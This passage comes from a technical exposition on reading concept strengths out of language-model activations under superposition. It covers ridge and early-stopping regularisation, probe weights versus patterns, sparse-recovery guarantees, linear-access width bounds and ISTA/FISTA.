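| Truncation to r = 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.71 | (0.50, 0.50) | 0.71 | 0.71 |

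There are many other filters. In *Projected iterated Tikhonov regularization in low precision* (2025), Drum, Nagy and Onisk apply ridge repeatedly, each time to what the previous pass left unexplained. After t passes the factor is 1 − (λ/(sⱼ² + λ))ᵗ, so a second pass in the example would raise the weak factor from 0.5 to 0.75. *Spectral Regularization Beyond Ridge Regression* (2026) places ridge in a two-parameter family that also contains an exponential filter, and proves that even a perfectly tuned ridge penalty is almost never the best member. Ridge is still the usual default, since it has only one number to tune.

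### Bias and variance

Damping introduces an error of its own. With a clean observation, ridge returns (0.74, 0.24) instead of the true code (1, 0). This *bias* has length 0.35 and comes from discarding half of the pattern that distinguishes the two concepts. At noise 0.1, the bias adds more error than damping removes. At noise 0.3, damping reduces the total error, but ridge returns (0.24, 0.79), which still ranks the wrong concept as stronger. For noise along this line, the two methods have equal error at about 0.14.

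The comparison also depends on the sign of the noise. The noise (0, 0.1) happens to push the code the same way as the bias. With (0, −0.1) the two nearly cancel, and ridge has an error of only 0.11 where least squares still has 0.495. For random noise with mean zero and variance σ² in each dimension, the cross terms average out, and the expected squared errors are

- 25.5σ² for least squares,
- 0.125 + 6.7σ² for ridge.

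Ridge is therefore better on average once σ exceeds about 0.08.

The same reasoning shows where the ridge filter comes from. Let cⱼ be the component of the true code along vⱼ. Keeping a fraction φ of it gives an expected squared error of

(1 − φ)²cⱼ² + φ²σ²/sⱼ²,

where the first term is the squared bias and the second is the variance of the noise. The minimum is at φ = sⱼ²/(sⱼ² + σ²/cⱼ²), which is the ridge factor with λ = σ²/cⱼ². If the concept strengths are uncorrelated, with mean zero and the same variance τ², then cⱼ² has the expected value τ² in every direction and a single penalty, λ = σ²/τ², suits them all. Ridge is then the best linear readout. Real concept strengths are mostly zero and occasionally large, which a variance does not describe, so a nonlinear method can do better.

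### Semi-convergence

Running gradient descent for longer always improves the fit to the activation, but it can make the code less accurate. Suppose the noise in the example is (0, −0.3), so the analyst observes (1, −0.3). The error in the code starts at 1 and falls to 0.03 after 19 steps. It then rises to 0.38 by step 34 and eventually to 1.49, the error of the least-squares solution. This behaviour, in which the iterates first approach the true code and later fit the noise, is called *semi-convergence*.

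This happens because the error that would remain without noise shrinks with every step, while the contribution of the noise grows. *Bandlimited signal reconstruction from orthogonally-projected data* (2025) separates the error into these two parts, and its rough rule is to stop when they are of similar size. At step 19 in the example, they are almost equal in size and have opposite signs, so they nearly cancel, which is why the minimum is so low. With the noise (0, 0.3), they have the same sign, and the lowest error is 0.72, after one step.

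The residual keeps falling even after the error starts to rise, so its decrease doesn't indicate when to stop. *A multi-level preconditioned Krylov method for the efficient solution of algebraic tomographic* (2013) reports this in simulated tomography with 1% noise, where the best number of iterations depended on the problem and was unknown in advance.

Faster algorithms reach the turning point sooner. Cornelio and colleagues tested six rules for choosing the step size on a heat-flow problem with 64 unknowns and 1% noise. Steepest descent took 97 iterations to reach its lowest relative error and the best adaptive rules took 29, but all six rules had a lowest error of 4.8% or 4.9%, with similar filter factors. An analyst who switches to a faster optimiser and keeps the old iteration count may therefore go well past the best answer. Haltmeier and Nguyen warn that early stopping can regularise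 a problem without the researcher noticing, and the researcher would then also not notice that such a switch had removed this protection.

### Choosing the penalty or the stopping time

If the length δ of the noise is known, there is no reason to fit the activation more closely than δ. The *discrepancy principle* therefore selects the largest penalty, or the first iteration, at which the residual's length is at most δ, often with a small safety margin. *Tikhonov and Landweber convergence rates* (2015) gives it as a stopping rule for Landweber iteration. For the observation (1, −0.3) with δ = 0.3, it stops at step 19, where the error is lowest. It does worse on the observation (1, 0.1) with δ = 0.1, because the noise cancels most of the weak component of the signal and the residual falls below 0.1 after one step. The code then has an error of 0.70, which running to convergence would have reduced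 to 0.495.

The principle can also set the size of a neural network. Zhu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Deep neural network yields regularization for ill-posed inverse problems*, represent the unknown solution by a neural network and enlarge the network until the residual reaches the noise level.

For a language model's activations, δ is hard to obtain, because the noise is whatever the dictionary leaves out and its size differs from input to input. The *L-curve* method does not require δ. The analyst solves the problem for many penalties and plots the length of the code against the length of the residual, both on logarithmic scales. When the penalty is too small, reducing it further makes the code much longer but barely improves the fit, and when it is too large, increasing it further worsens the fit but barely shortens the code. The plot often has a corner between these two ranges, and the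 analyst chooses the penalty at that corner. This is a heuristic, and some problems have no clear corner.

*Cross-validation* hides part of the data, fits the rest and chooses the penalty whose fit best predicts the hidden part. For a single activation, this could mean hiding some of its m coordinates. The method works well when the noise in the hidden coordinates is independent of the noise in the others. A concept missing from the dictionary breaks this independence because it contributes to many coordinates at once. Cross-validation may then choose a penalty whose code imitates the missing concept with the available ones.

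### A measured comparison from medical imaging

Dual-energy CT poses almost the same problem as the two-concept example, and researchers can measure how much regularisation helps there. The scanner records X-ray attenuation at two energies, and each material attenuates the two energies in known proportions. Every pixel therefore gives two equations for the amounts of two materials. *Using Edge-Preserving Algorithm with Non-local Mean for Significantly Improved Image-Domain Material Decomposition* (2016) writes the direct solution as a matrix inverse and notes that it greatly increases the noise.

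In 2014 medical physicists compared direct inversion with a regularised iterative method. Their objective combined a least-squares term with a quadratic penalty on differences between neighbouring pixels, and they weakened the penalty at the edges of objects. They weighted the least-squares term by the inverse covariance of the decomposed images, because inversion produces correlated errors in the two materials, as it did for the two concepts. On a standard test object, the iterative method lowered the standard deviation of the noise by more than 98% and still resolved 8 line pairs per centimetre, the same as the original CT images. A denoising scheme that ignored the correlations achieved the same noise reduction only by blurring the images to 6 line pairs per centimetre. On a model of a human head, the iterative method reduced the noise by over 97%.

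Penalised iteration is still used. *Dual-energy cardiac DSA imaging using a dual-layer flat-panel detector* (2026) applies it to heart imaging because the analytical solution can amplify noise severely, but penalises total variation instead of squared differences.

Such large gains are unlikely for concept strengths. A pixel usually contains the same material as its neighbours, so the penalty can average over many measurements of nearly the same quantity. An activation's code has no natural neighbours, and a plain ridge penalty adds only the assumption that strengths are small. The lesson about correlated errors should carry over better, because an analyst who smooths or thresholds the estimated strengths one by one discards information about which errors occur together.

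### Probe weights and concept directions

The discussion so far assumes that the analyst knows the dictionary. Without it, an analyst with labelled data usually looks for a single concept by training a *probe*, a linear function of the activation that predicts the label. The probe's weights form a readout, which can point in a very different direction from the concept. In the example, the least-squares readout for the first concept is the first row of D⁺, (1, −3.43), which is about 74 degrees from the concept direction, (1, 0). The large negative weight cancels the second concept and carries no information about where the first one lies.

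Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) made this point about brain recordings in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*. They call the readout a *filter* and the direction a *pattern*. In their simplest case, one sensor records a brain signal plus the heartbeat, and another records only the heartbeat. The best filter is (1, −1), which gives both sensors equally large weights, although only the first contains the signal. In another case, the best classifier gave twice as much weight to a sensor with no information about the class as to the informative one. This raised the correlation with the class label from 0.83 to 0.92, because the uninformative sensor helped to cancel noise in the informative one. A surgeon who read such weights as a map of brain function could operate on the wrong area.

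Haufe and colleagues also show how to get from a filter to a pattern. For a single probe with weights w, the pattern is proportional to

Σw,

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations. This is the covariance between the activation and the probe's output. If the two strengths in the example are uncorrelated and vary equally, the formula turns (1, −3.43) back into (1, 0).

The difference between a probe's weights and its pattern is large in language models. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, took activations from a model that was reasoning step by step and inserted them into a run that had to answer immediately. They trained 150 probes to predict which insertions would produce the right answer. The median cosine between weights and pattern was 0.30 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.23 in Qwen 2.5 7B. The pattern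 was almost identical to the difference between the mean activations of the two classes, with a median cosine of 0.99, and it changed much less than the weights when they retrained the probe on different questions. These probes already had a ridge penalty, chosen by cross-validation for predictive accuracy.

Fitting a probe is also an inverse problem, with its own noise amplification. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, show that along each principal component of the activations, ridge regression on N examples gives the weight

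(covariance with the label) / (variance + λ/N).

A component unrelated to the label still has a small covariance with it by chance. Without a penalty, dividing this covariance by the component's variance gives a large weight when the variance is tiny. Emneby and colleagues tested this effect in Llama-2-7B with probes for people's birth years. They copied the part of the activation along a probe's direction from one person's prompt to another's and checked whether the predicted decade changed to match. With the unpenalised probe, the squared error was 13.7, the same as without any intervention. With the best ridge penalty it fell to 7.1, close to the 6.4 for a direction trained directly to change the prediction. A larger penalty made the results worse again.

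They chose that penalty by measuring the effect of the intervention. Accuracy on new data would have been an unreliable guide. In a small transformer, the unpenalised probe predicted held-out labels ten times more accurately than the ridge probe, yet moving activations along its direction did almost nothing. In both of Emneby and colleagues' test cases, steering worked because ridge rotated the fitted direction. *Molecules Meet Language* (2026) uses unpenalised regression to steer a model of molecules because ridge may cause this rotation. As the penalty grows, the weights turn towards the covariance between the activations and the label, which is the pattern. *Continuum directions for supervised dimension reduction* (2016) describes the same path for classifiers, from the optimal discriminant to the difference between class means.

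Patterns have a weakness of their own. If the noise is unrelated to concept i, the covariance between the activation and its strength is

Σⱼ Cov(zⱼ, zᵢ) dⱼ,

which includes the direction of every concept that tends to occur with it. If dogs in the training pictures usually stand on grass, the pattern for "dog" contains some "grass". *Beyond Decodability* (2026) proposes an *encoding probe*, which predicts the activation from the properties instead of the reverse. Including "dog" and "grass" in the same regression can separate their contributions, provided that both have labels and sometimes occur apart.

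In *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence in Deep Vision Networks*, Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas (2025) learn a readout and a concept direction together for each concept, without labels. They find the readouts by grouping activations that point in similar directions, then estimate the concept directions from the readouts and the activations. To tie the pairs to the network's behaviour, they add a training term that aligns the activations on which the concept detectors are undecided with those on which the network's prediction is uncertain. On synthetic data, the method recovered the true pairs where earlier methods failed. The true pairs are unknown for real vision networks, so the evidence there comes from indirect tests, such as generating images that strongly activate a learned direction. In practice, the readout can be used to detect a concept,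 and the concept direction can be added or removed to test what the concept does.

### Why quadratic penalties spread strength over similar concepts

Suppose two concepts have identical directions and the activation contains one unit of that direction. The codes (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.5) fit equally well, but their squared lengths are 1 and 0.5, so ridge gives the even split. With ten identical directions, each would get a strength of 0.1. Similar directions behave in nearly the same way. In the example, raising the penalty from 0.04 to 1 changes the code for the clean observation from (0.74, 0.24) to (0.35, 0.31). If a dictionary had separate directions for "dog", "puppy" and "terrier", ridge would tend to show all three at moderate strength whenever one was present.

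A quadratic penalty also does not remove small strengths. The penalty λz² is almost flat near zero, so reducing a strength from 0.01 to 0 barely lowers it, and almost every concept keeps a nonzero value. *Semantically Interpretable and Controllable Filter Sets* (2019) reported a related effect in an image autoencoder with a quadratic penalty on its weights. The autoencoder reconstructed a test image well, but its responses were dense and had no recognisable meaning.

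Better tuning cannot solve this problem under superposition. All three methods build the code from the patterns vⱼ, so they all approach the minimum-norm solution as the damping weakens. In the three-direction version of the example, that solution split the first concept's strength almost evenly between the first concept and the second, which was absent.

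## When sparsity makes the answer unique and stable

Instead of the shortest code, an analyst who expects few concepts to be active can look for the one with the fewest nonzero entries. Take the three-direction example again, with d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (0.96, 0.28) and d₃ = (0, 1). If only the first concept is active, with strength 1, the codes that reproduce the activation (1, 0) are

(1, 0, 0) + t(−0.96, 1, −0.28)

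for every number t. Only t = 0 leaves a single nonzero entry, so the limit k = 1 picks out the true code from the whole line.

The limit k = 2 is too loose for this dictionary. If the third concept is also active, with strength 0.1, the activation is (1, 0.1). Three codes with two active concepts reproduce it exactly: the true code (1, 0, 0.1), (0.657, 0.357, 0), and (0, 1.04, −0.19). The number of active concepts an analyst can allow depends on the dictionary.

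### Why sets of 2k directions matter

Suppose two different codes z and z′, each with at most k active concepts, produce the same activation. Then D(z − z′) = 0. The two codes may share no active concepts, so their difference can have up to 2k nonzero entries. Therefore, some set of at most 2k concept directions is linearly dependent.

The converse also holds. If 2k directions are dependent, some weighted sum of them is zero. Putting half the weights into z and the other half, with their signs reversed, into z′ gives two different codes that each have at most k active concepts and produce the same activation.

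The *spark* of a dictionary is the smallest number of its columns that are linearly dependent. Every code with at most k active concepts is unique exactly when the spark exceeds 2k. The three-direction dictionary and the pentagon both have spark 3, because no two of their directions are parallel but any three vectors in a plane are dependent, so uniqueness is guaranteed only for k = 1. In m dimensions the spark is at most m + 1, so the guarantee can't hold for k above m/2. Random directions have this maximum spark with probability 1, but the spark of a given dictionary is usually intractable to compute, as Barin-Pacela and colleagues note. With 32,768 concepts, there are about 10²⁹³ sets of 100 columns to check.

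When two codes collide, no decoder can recover both. Shi and colleagues show this with three directions that sum to zero, as in the colour example. If all three concepts are active with strength t, the activation is zero, as it is when none are active, so any decoder must return the same answer in both cases. The two codes are t√3 apart, so that answer is wrong by at least t√3/2 in one of the cases, and this error grows without limit as t grows. Three directions in a plane cannot be further apart than these, so spreading the directions out does not prevent the collision. The collision disappears only if the three concepts are never active together.

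The spark does not account for signs, and knowing the signs can help. These three directions have spark 3, yet ruling out negative strengths made codes with two active colours unique. This is because every vector in the null space is a multiple of (1, 1, 1), and if two nonnegative codes differ by a nonzero multiple of it, the larger code has all three colours active.

### From uniqueness to stability

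Noise can cause large errors even when the answer is unique, because independent directions can still be nearly dependent. Suppose the analyst knows that exactly one concept is active and observes (1, 0.1), where the 0.1 is noise. The best fit with a single concept is d₁ at strength 1, which is exactly right, whereas least squares with both d₁ and d₂ had an error of 0.495 on the same observation. But the reading along d₂ rises with the vertical noise and exceeds the reading along d₁ once the noise passes 0.143. With noise of 0.15, the best single concept is d₂, and the error is 1.42, more than nine times the noise.

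To bound such jumps, suppose the noise has length at most ε, and let ẑ be any code with at most k active concepts that fits the activation y to within ε. Then Dẑ and Dz both lie within ε of y, so D(ẑ − z) has length at most 2ε. The error ẑ − z has at most 2k nonzero entries, so it can be large only if D greatly shrinks some vector that sparse.

The *restricted isometry constant* measures this shrinkage. Candes, Romberg and Tao (2005), in *Stable Signal Recovery from Incomplete and Inaccurate Measurements*, define δₛ as the smallest number for which

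(1 − δₛ)‖c‖² ≤ ‖Dc‖² ≤ (1 + δₛ)‖c‖²

holds for every code c with at most s nonzero entries. Equivalently, the squared singular values of every set of s columns lie between 1 − δₛ and 1 + δₛ. The full dictionary may have an enormous null space, provided that every small set of its columns is well conditioned. For the code ẑ above, the definition gives

‖ẑ − z‖ ≤ 2ε / √(1 − δ₂ₖ).

In the three-direction example with k = 1, the closest pair has cosine 0.96, so δ₂ = 0.96 and the bound is 10ε. The jump at noise 0.15 comes close to this bound.

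Restricted isometry constants are as hard to compute as the spark. *Coherence*, the largest absolute cosine between two different concept directions, requires only a comparison of all pairs. Writing μ for the coherence, δ₂ equals μ, and δₛ is at most (s − 1)μ, because each direction in a set of s overlaps with s − 1 others by at most μ. Setting s = 2k shows that sparse codes are unique whenever

k < (1 + 1/μ)/2.

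*Stable Recovery of Sparse Overcomplete Representations in the Presence of Noise* (Donoho, Elad and Temlyakov, 2006) showed that sparsity and a favourable dictionary together make recovery stable, although sparse representation is unstable in general. *On the stable recovery of the sparsest overcomplete representations* (Babaie-Zadeh and Jutten, 2010) restates the 2006 result that a code below this same threshold is stable against noise.

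Coherence is convenient but gives a pessimistic limit on k. It cannot fall below the Welch bound, √((n − m)/(m(n − 1))), which is 0.0146 for 32,768 concepts in 4,096 dimensions. A dictionary close to that bound, with a coherence of 1/64, would guarantee uniqueness for up to 32 active concepts. For the same number of random directions, the largest of the 537 million cosines is about 0.09, which guarantees uniqueness for only up to 5 active concepts. The spark of those random directions guarantees it for up to 2,048. The coherence limit is so much lower because it assumes that every overlap in a set is as large as the largest one and that they all add up in the worst way.

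Restricted isometry avoids most of this loss. For Gaussian random directions, Candes and colleagues cite proofs that the restricted isometry constants stay small, with overwhelming probability, as long as k is at most a constant times m/log(n/m). This limit on k grows almost in proportion to m, whereas the limit from coherence grows only as √m once there are many more concepts than dimensions.

### The stability theorem for L1 minimisation

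Trying every set of k concepts is infeasible. The usual substitute is to minimise the L1 norm ‖z‖₁, the sum of the absolute strengths, subject to

‖y − Dz‖ ≤ ε.

This problem is convex, and without noise it is a linear program, for which efficient algorithms exist (the next section describes several).

Splitting one concept's strength across several directions can lower a quadratic penalty but not the L1 norm. Suppose a single concept is active with strength 1, and some other code c reproduces its direction. That direction has length 1, and by the triangle inequality, a weighted sum of unit vectors is no longer than the sum of the absolute weights. So ‖c‖₁ is at least 1, with equality only if every direction c uses is parallel to the original. If no two dictionary directions are parallel and there is no noise, L1 minimisation therefore recovers every one-concept code exactly.

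Minimizing the L1 norm can fail when two concepts are active. The three codes that reproduced (1, 0.1) have L1 norms of 1.1, 1.014 and 1.23, and the smallest belongs to (0.657, 0.357, 0), which is wrong. Least squares returned the same code before the analyst discovered the third concept.

Candes and colleagues prove that neither kind of failure can be severe if the dictionary is good enough. Suppose the true code has at most k active concepts, the noise has length at most ε, and

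δ₃ₖ + 3δ₄ₖ < 2.

Then the L1 solution ẑ satisfies

‖ẑ − z‖ ≤ Cε,

where C depends only on δ₄ₖ. It is about 8.82 when δ₄ₖ = 1/5 and 10.47 when δ₄ₖ = 1/4. The number of concepts does not appear in the bound, and without noise the recovery is exact.

The proof looks at the error h = ẑ − z. Both codes fit the activation to within ε, so Dh has length at most 2ε. The true code also satisfies the constraint, so the minimiser cannot have a larger L1 norm. Any strength that h places on inactive concepts must therefore come with an equal or greater reduction on the active ones:

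(L1 norm of h on inactive concepts) ≤ (L1 norm of h on active concepts).

An error of this shape has most of its length on the k active concepts and the 3k largest mistakes. The restricted isometry property prevents D from shrinking such a vector much, so h must be short because Dh is short. A nonzero vector in the null space would have to be spread over many more entries than the inequality allows. The order 4k in the condition comes from this grouping, and other proofs need only order 2k, which is enough to separate two k-sparse codes. In 2008 Candès obtained a similar guarantee under δ₂ₖ < √2 − 1, or about 0.41. *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition* (Vompa, 2026) also uses this condition to describe nonlinear decoding.

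Candes and colleagues extend the theorem to codes that are only approximately sparse. Let z* be the true code with all but its k largest strengths set to zero. The error is then at most

C₁ε + C₂‖z − z*‖₁/√k,

with C₁ about 12.04 and C₂ about 8.77 when δ₄ₖ = 1/5. The extra term is the price of the ignored tail. If the j-th largest strength falls as j⁻ʳ with r > 1, the term shrinks as k^(1/2 − r), the same rate as the error of an analyst who knew the whole code and kept its k largest entries.

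These bounds limit noise amplification to a fixed factor, whereas inverting the full dictionary could amplify noise without limit. An analyst who knew in advance which k concepts were active could solve for them by least squares, which would multiply the noise by at most 1/√0.8, or about 1.12, when δₖ = 1/5. Candes and colleagues argue that no method can do fundamentally better than an error proportional to the noise, so not knowing the active concepts increases the error of L1 minimisation only by a constant factor. Candes and Tao (2004) also argue in *Near Optimal Signal Recovery From Random Projections* that a linear program recovers sparse or compressible signals from a small number of random measurements, and that in general no other set of equally many measurements allows higher accuracy.

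A guarantee of 8.82ε improves on guessing zero for every concept only if the noise's length is less than about 11% of the code's, or 1.3% in squared length. If the dictionary leaves 10% of a neural network activation's squared length unexplained, the theorem gives no useful bound, although the actual error may be much smaller.

A faint background makes the error bound worse. In the noise-folding example, 50 concepts had strength 1, and all 32,768 had random background strengths with a standard deviation of 0.05. The absolute background strengths add up to about 1,300. Dividing by √50 and multiplying by 8.77 gives an error bound of about 1,600, while guessing zero for every strength gives an error of only 11.5. Treating the background as noise in the activation lowers the bound to about 80, which still exceeds 7.1, the length of the vector of 50 active strengths.

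The coherence version requires more sparsity. Candes and colleagues report that Donoho, Elad and Temlyakov proved stable L1 recovery for at most (1 + 1/μ)/4 active concepts, half the limit for the sparsest code. For the dictionary with coherence 1/64, the limit is 16.

### Linear representation and linear access

L1 minimisation adapts to each activation, because which concepts it selects depends on y. A linear probe applies the same weights to every activation. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, use this difference to separate two claims that researchers often treat as one. *Linear representation* means that concepts add up to the activation, y = Dz. *Linear access* means that for each concept there is a fixed probe vector rᵢ whose dot product with the activation is close to that concept's strength:

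|rᵢ·y − zᵢ| < η for every allowed code and every i,

where η is the tolerance. The model y = Dz does not imply the second claim. Elhage and colleagues had argued that linear representation makes concepts linearly accessible, so that a neuron in the next layer can pick one out in a single step.

Linear access requires each probe to be nearly perpendicular to the directions of the other concepts, but those directions need not be nearly perpendicular to one another. Garg and colleagues start from nearly perpendicular vectors cᵢ, a and b, and set dᵢ = cᵢ + λa and rᵢ = cᵢ + λb. With λ = 3, any two concept directions have a cosine of about 0.9, as do any two probes, yet each probe has a cosine of only 0.1 with its own concept's direction. The probes still read the strengths accurately because the large shared parts, λa and λb, are nearly perpendicular to each other. This is an extreme form of the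 difference between filters and patterns described in the previous section.

The arrangement has drawbacks. Each probe has length √10, so it can multiply noise by about 3.2, and the proof requires a much wider layer than for λ = 0. Garg and colleagues also show that if all directions and probes have length 1 and the tolerance approaches zero, each probe must align with its own concept direction and the directions of different concepts must become perpendicular.

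How wide must the layer be? For L1 minimisation, a width of order k log(n/k) suffices with suitable random directions. Garg and colleagues prove that when a single linear readout has to work for every code with at most k active concepts and strengths between −1 and 1,

- a width of order k² log n is enough, and
- a width of order (k²/log k) log(n/k) is necessary,

at a fixed tolerance. The cost of having many concepts active at once is therefore almost quadratic.

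The upper bound uses the concept directions as probes. If the coherence is below η/k, each active concept adds less than η/k of interference to any reading, so k of them together add less than η. Random directions have a coherence this low once m is large enough.

The lower bound must hold for every pair of dictionary and readout. The dot products of all probes with all concept directions form an n × n matrix whose diagonal entries must be near 1 but whose rank is at most m. Noga Alon proved that the off-diagonal entries of such a matrix cannot all be tiny. Garg and colleagues apply his theorem to every large group of concepts, so each group must contain a pair that interferes by more than η/k. Turán's theorem, a result about graphs, then implies that there are so many interfering pairs that some probe must have at least 2k large overlaps. At least k of these overlaps have the same sign,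 so an input that activates k such concepts at full strength pushes the probe's reading off by more than η.

### The figures for a million concepts

Barin-Pacela and colleagues illustrate the gap with a million concepts, of which 100 are active at once. The two formulas give

k ln(n/k) = 100 × 9.21 ≈ 920 and (k²/ln k) ln(n/k) = 2,171 × 9.21 ≈ 20,000.

A typical transformer width of 4,096 lies between them, which suggests that sparse optimisation could recover the concepts and a linear probe could not.

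Both numbers leave out unknown constants. If the constant for sparse optimisation were above 4.4, the first number would also exceed 4,096. The second number relies on a lower bound from Garg and colleagues that holds only for tolerances above √5·k^1.5/√n. That threshold is 2.24 for these values, and guessing zero satisfies any tolerance above 1. With a tolerance of 0.5 and a million concepts, the theorem covers at most 36 active concepts. Garg and colleagues say they are mainly interested in k of order log n, or about 14 here.

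They also prove a version for concepts that are either on or off, where the readout only has to put the two cases on opposite sides of a threshold. They state it for k below √n, which would include this example, but the proof applies Alon's theorem to groups of n/(4k + 1) concepts, which requires n to exceed about 4k³, or four million here. The comparison is therefore best read as an illustration of how the two requirements grow.

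The proof by Garg and colleagues shows that about 4k² ln n/η² dimensions are enough for n concepts with k active at once, where η is the tolerance. For a million concepts with 100 active and a tolerance of 0.5, that is 2.2 million dimensions, more than one per concept. In 4,096 dimensions, the same proof covers a million concepts only if at most four are active at once.

### Every sparse input or a typical one

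A requirement that covers every sparse input also covers the input that happens to combine the worst k concepts for some probe. Vompa asks for less. Fix a set of k active concepts, draw all the concept directions at random, and require the readings dᵢ·y to be accurate with high probability. The overlaps then have random signs and partly cancel, so the interference grows as √k instead of k. If q is the permitted probability of failure, a sufficient width without noise is

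m ≥ (2k/η²) ln(2n/q),

which is of order k log n. There is no contradiction with the nearly quadratic lower bound. Garg and colleagues require one dictionary and one readout that work for all sets of k concepts, whereas Vompa fixes the set first and allows an unlucky dictionary to fail on it. A random dictionary can work for most sets and still fail for some.

The table compares the results for a million concepts with 100 active, a tolerance of 0.5 and, where it applies, a 1% probability of failure.

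| Requirement | Width without constants | Width with the constants in the proof |
|---|---|---|
| L1 minimisation, every sparse code | k ln(n/k) ≈ 920 | Constant unspecified |
| One linear readout, every sparse code: necessary | (k²/ln k) ln(n/k) ≈ 20,000 | Constant unspecified, and k is outside the proved range |
| One linear readout, every sparse code: sufficient | k² ln n ≈ 138,000 | 2.2 million |
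| One linear readout, one fixed set of concepts: sufficient | k ln n ≈ 1,400 | 15,300 |

For a typical input, 20,000 dimensions would be more than enough for a linear readout of random directions, but 4,096 would be too few. With 100 concepts active at strength 1 in 4,096 dimensions, the interference in each reading has a standard deviation of √(100/4,096), or about 0.16. About 690 of the million inactive concepts then read above 0.5, although only 100 concepts are active. Vompa's formula guarantees success in 4,096 dimensions for up to 26 active concepts, but this bound is conservative. Vompa also used a Gaussian approximation like the one used here. In simulations with up to 4,096 concepts and 40,000 trials per setting, the approximation closely matched the observed failure rate when failures were rare.

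Noise and interference must together stay within the tolerance η. Vompa's proof reserves a fraction a of it for noise, which leaves (1 − a)η for interference and multiplies the required width by 1/(1 − a)². In practice the reservation is unnecessary, because only the sum of the two errors matters and, if they are independent, their variances add. In 15,300 dimensions, the interference has a standard deviation of 0.08, and inactive concepts almost never cross a cut-off of 0.5. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 in each dimension raises the total standard deviation to 0.13, and about 50 inactive concepts cross the cut-off. A layer must therefore be wider than a clean activation requires if it is to tolerate noise.

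### Recovery with a single ReLU

The toy networks of Elhage and colleagues read concepts as ReLU(Dᵀy + b). Garg and colleagues show that this nonlinear readout does not improve the worst-case scaling for deciding which concepts are active. The offset and ReLU never reverse the order of two linear readings of a concept, so they can separate active from inactive cases only if a threshold on the linear reading already does.

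Ivanitskiy and colleagues work out when this readout identifies exactly the active concepts, assuming that every strength is 0 or 1 and that there is no noise. Their condition for all inputs with at most k active concepts is one that an analyst can actually check. For unit directions, the highest reading an inactive concept can receive is the sum of its k largest positive overlaps. The lowest reading an active concept can receive is 1 minus the sum of its k − 1 largest negative overlaps, taken as positive numbers. A suitable offset exists exactly when the highest false reading lies below the lowest true one, that is, when for every concept

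(sum of the k largest positive overlaps) + (sum of the k − 1 largest negative overlaps) < 1.

The pentagon meets the condition for k = 1, where the value is 0.31, but not for k = 2, where it is 0.31 + 0.31 + 0.81 = 1.43. This agrees with the collisions described earlier for two active concepts.

If all overlaps have the same size, as in an *equiangular tight frame*, the largest possible k is of order √m. For Gaussian random directions the guaranteed k is of order √(m/log n), in line with the nearly quadratic width that Garg and colleagues require. Ivanitskiy and colleagues find a much better rate when each concept is active independently with the same probability. For a unit-norm tight frame with low coherence, the readout then succeeds with high probability as long as the expected number of active concepts is at most of order m/log n.

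The better rate does not yet help at the size of a real layer. For 32,768 concepts in 4,096 dimensions with a coherence of 1/64 and a 1% chance of failure, the theorem for random inputs allows about 22 active concepts on average, fewer than the 32 guaranteed by the condition for all inputs. Random directions have a coherence of about 0.09, and the theorem for random inputs gives no guarantee for them because it requires a coherence below 0.048. These are limits of the proofs, and the readout may succeed beyond them.

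### Whether trained networks meet the conditions

None of these theorems shows that a language model's concepts are recoverable. Shi and colleagues stress that the guarantee for sparse optimisation carries over to a trained network only if someone checks that its dictionary has the required property. Vompa calls the link between linear access and how language models work speculative, and says it is unknown how much the models rely on linear access.

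The check is difficult because the true dictionary is unknown (the section "Learning the concept directions from activations" covers its estimation). An analyst can measure the coherence of a learned dictionary and apply the criterion of Ivanitskiy and colleagues, but as with the condition number, a good score may reflect the learning method instead of the network. Testing random sets of columns can show that the restricted isometry constant is bad but cannot rule this out, because the sample probably misses the worst set.

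The conditions that guarantee recovery for every sparse input are also easy to violate. If two directions have a cosine of 0.5, δ₃ₖ and δ₄ₖ are both at least 0.5, so the dictionary fails the condition δ₃ₖ + 3δ₄ₖ < 2 even if all its other directions are perpendicular. Related concepts probably produce such pairs. Shi and colleagues review toy models trained on correlated data, in which concept directions form clusters and cycles instead of spreading out evenly. A dictionary with a few close pairs can still allow accurate recovery on inputs that do not involve them, but the theorem no longer guarantees it.

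The results for typical inputs assume that the directions are random with respect to which concepts occur together, but training can favor directions that violate this assumption. Vompa's example is that "Christmas" and "December" may have similar directions because they often appear in the same text. When both are present, the overlap strengthens both readings and does little harm. In a text about Christmas in July, it produces a false reading for December. A network could therefore pass a test of linear access on ordinary text and fail on unusual combinations.

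## Iterative algorithms for finding the active concepts

The theorems in the previous section describe good sparse codes but do not show how to compute them. Finding the best fit with at most k active concepts is NP-hard in general, so an analyst who knows the dictionary either solves the L1 problem instead or builds the code through a series of quick guesses. The algorithms below all start from z = 0 and repeatedly compute the residual r = y − Dz and its readings along all concept directions, Dᵀr. They differ in how they use these readings to update the code.

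Most of the computation goes into the readings. For 32,768 concepts in 4,096 dimensions, they take nm = 134 million multiplications, about as many as one pass through the encoder of a sparse autoencoder of that size. Computing Dz uses only the columns of the active concepts, so it takes few multiplications while the code is sparse.

### ISTA and FISTA

The *iterative shrinkage-thresholding algorithm*, or ISTA, minimises

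½‖y − Dz‖² + λ‖z‖₁,

which statisticians call the *lasso*. The penalty λ replaces the noise limit ε from the previous section. Each iteration has two steps:

1. Gradient step: a = z + αDᵀ(y − Dz).
2. Soft threshold: move every entry of a towards zero by αλ, and set it to zero if it is already closer than that.

The first step is Landweber iteration, which on its own would converge to the least-squares solution, with its amplified noise. The soft threshold limits this noise. Once ISTA has converged, every active concept has a residual reading of exactly λ in absolute value, and every inactive concept has one of at most λ. A concept therefore stays at zero unless it explains enough of what the other concepts leave unexplained. If the activation contained only Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in each dimension, the code would be all zeros whenever λ exceeded the largest noise reading,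 which is around 4.6σ for 32,768 concepts.

FISTA, the "fast" version that Amir Beck and Marc Teboulle published in 2009, applies the same two steps to a point slightly beyond the current code,

w = zₜ + βₜ(zₜ − zₜ₋₁),

where βₜ rises from 0 towards 1. This momentum costs almost nothing per iteration. For a step size α of at most 1/s₁², where s₁ is the largest singular value, the objective after t iterations exceeds its minimum by at most

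‖z*‖²/(2αt) for ISTA and 2‖z*‖²/(α(t + 1)²) for FISTA,

where z* is the minimiser.

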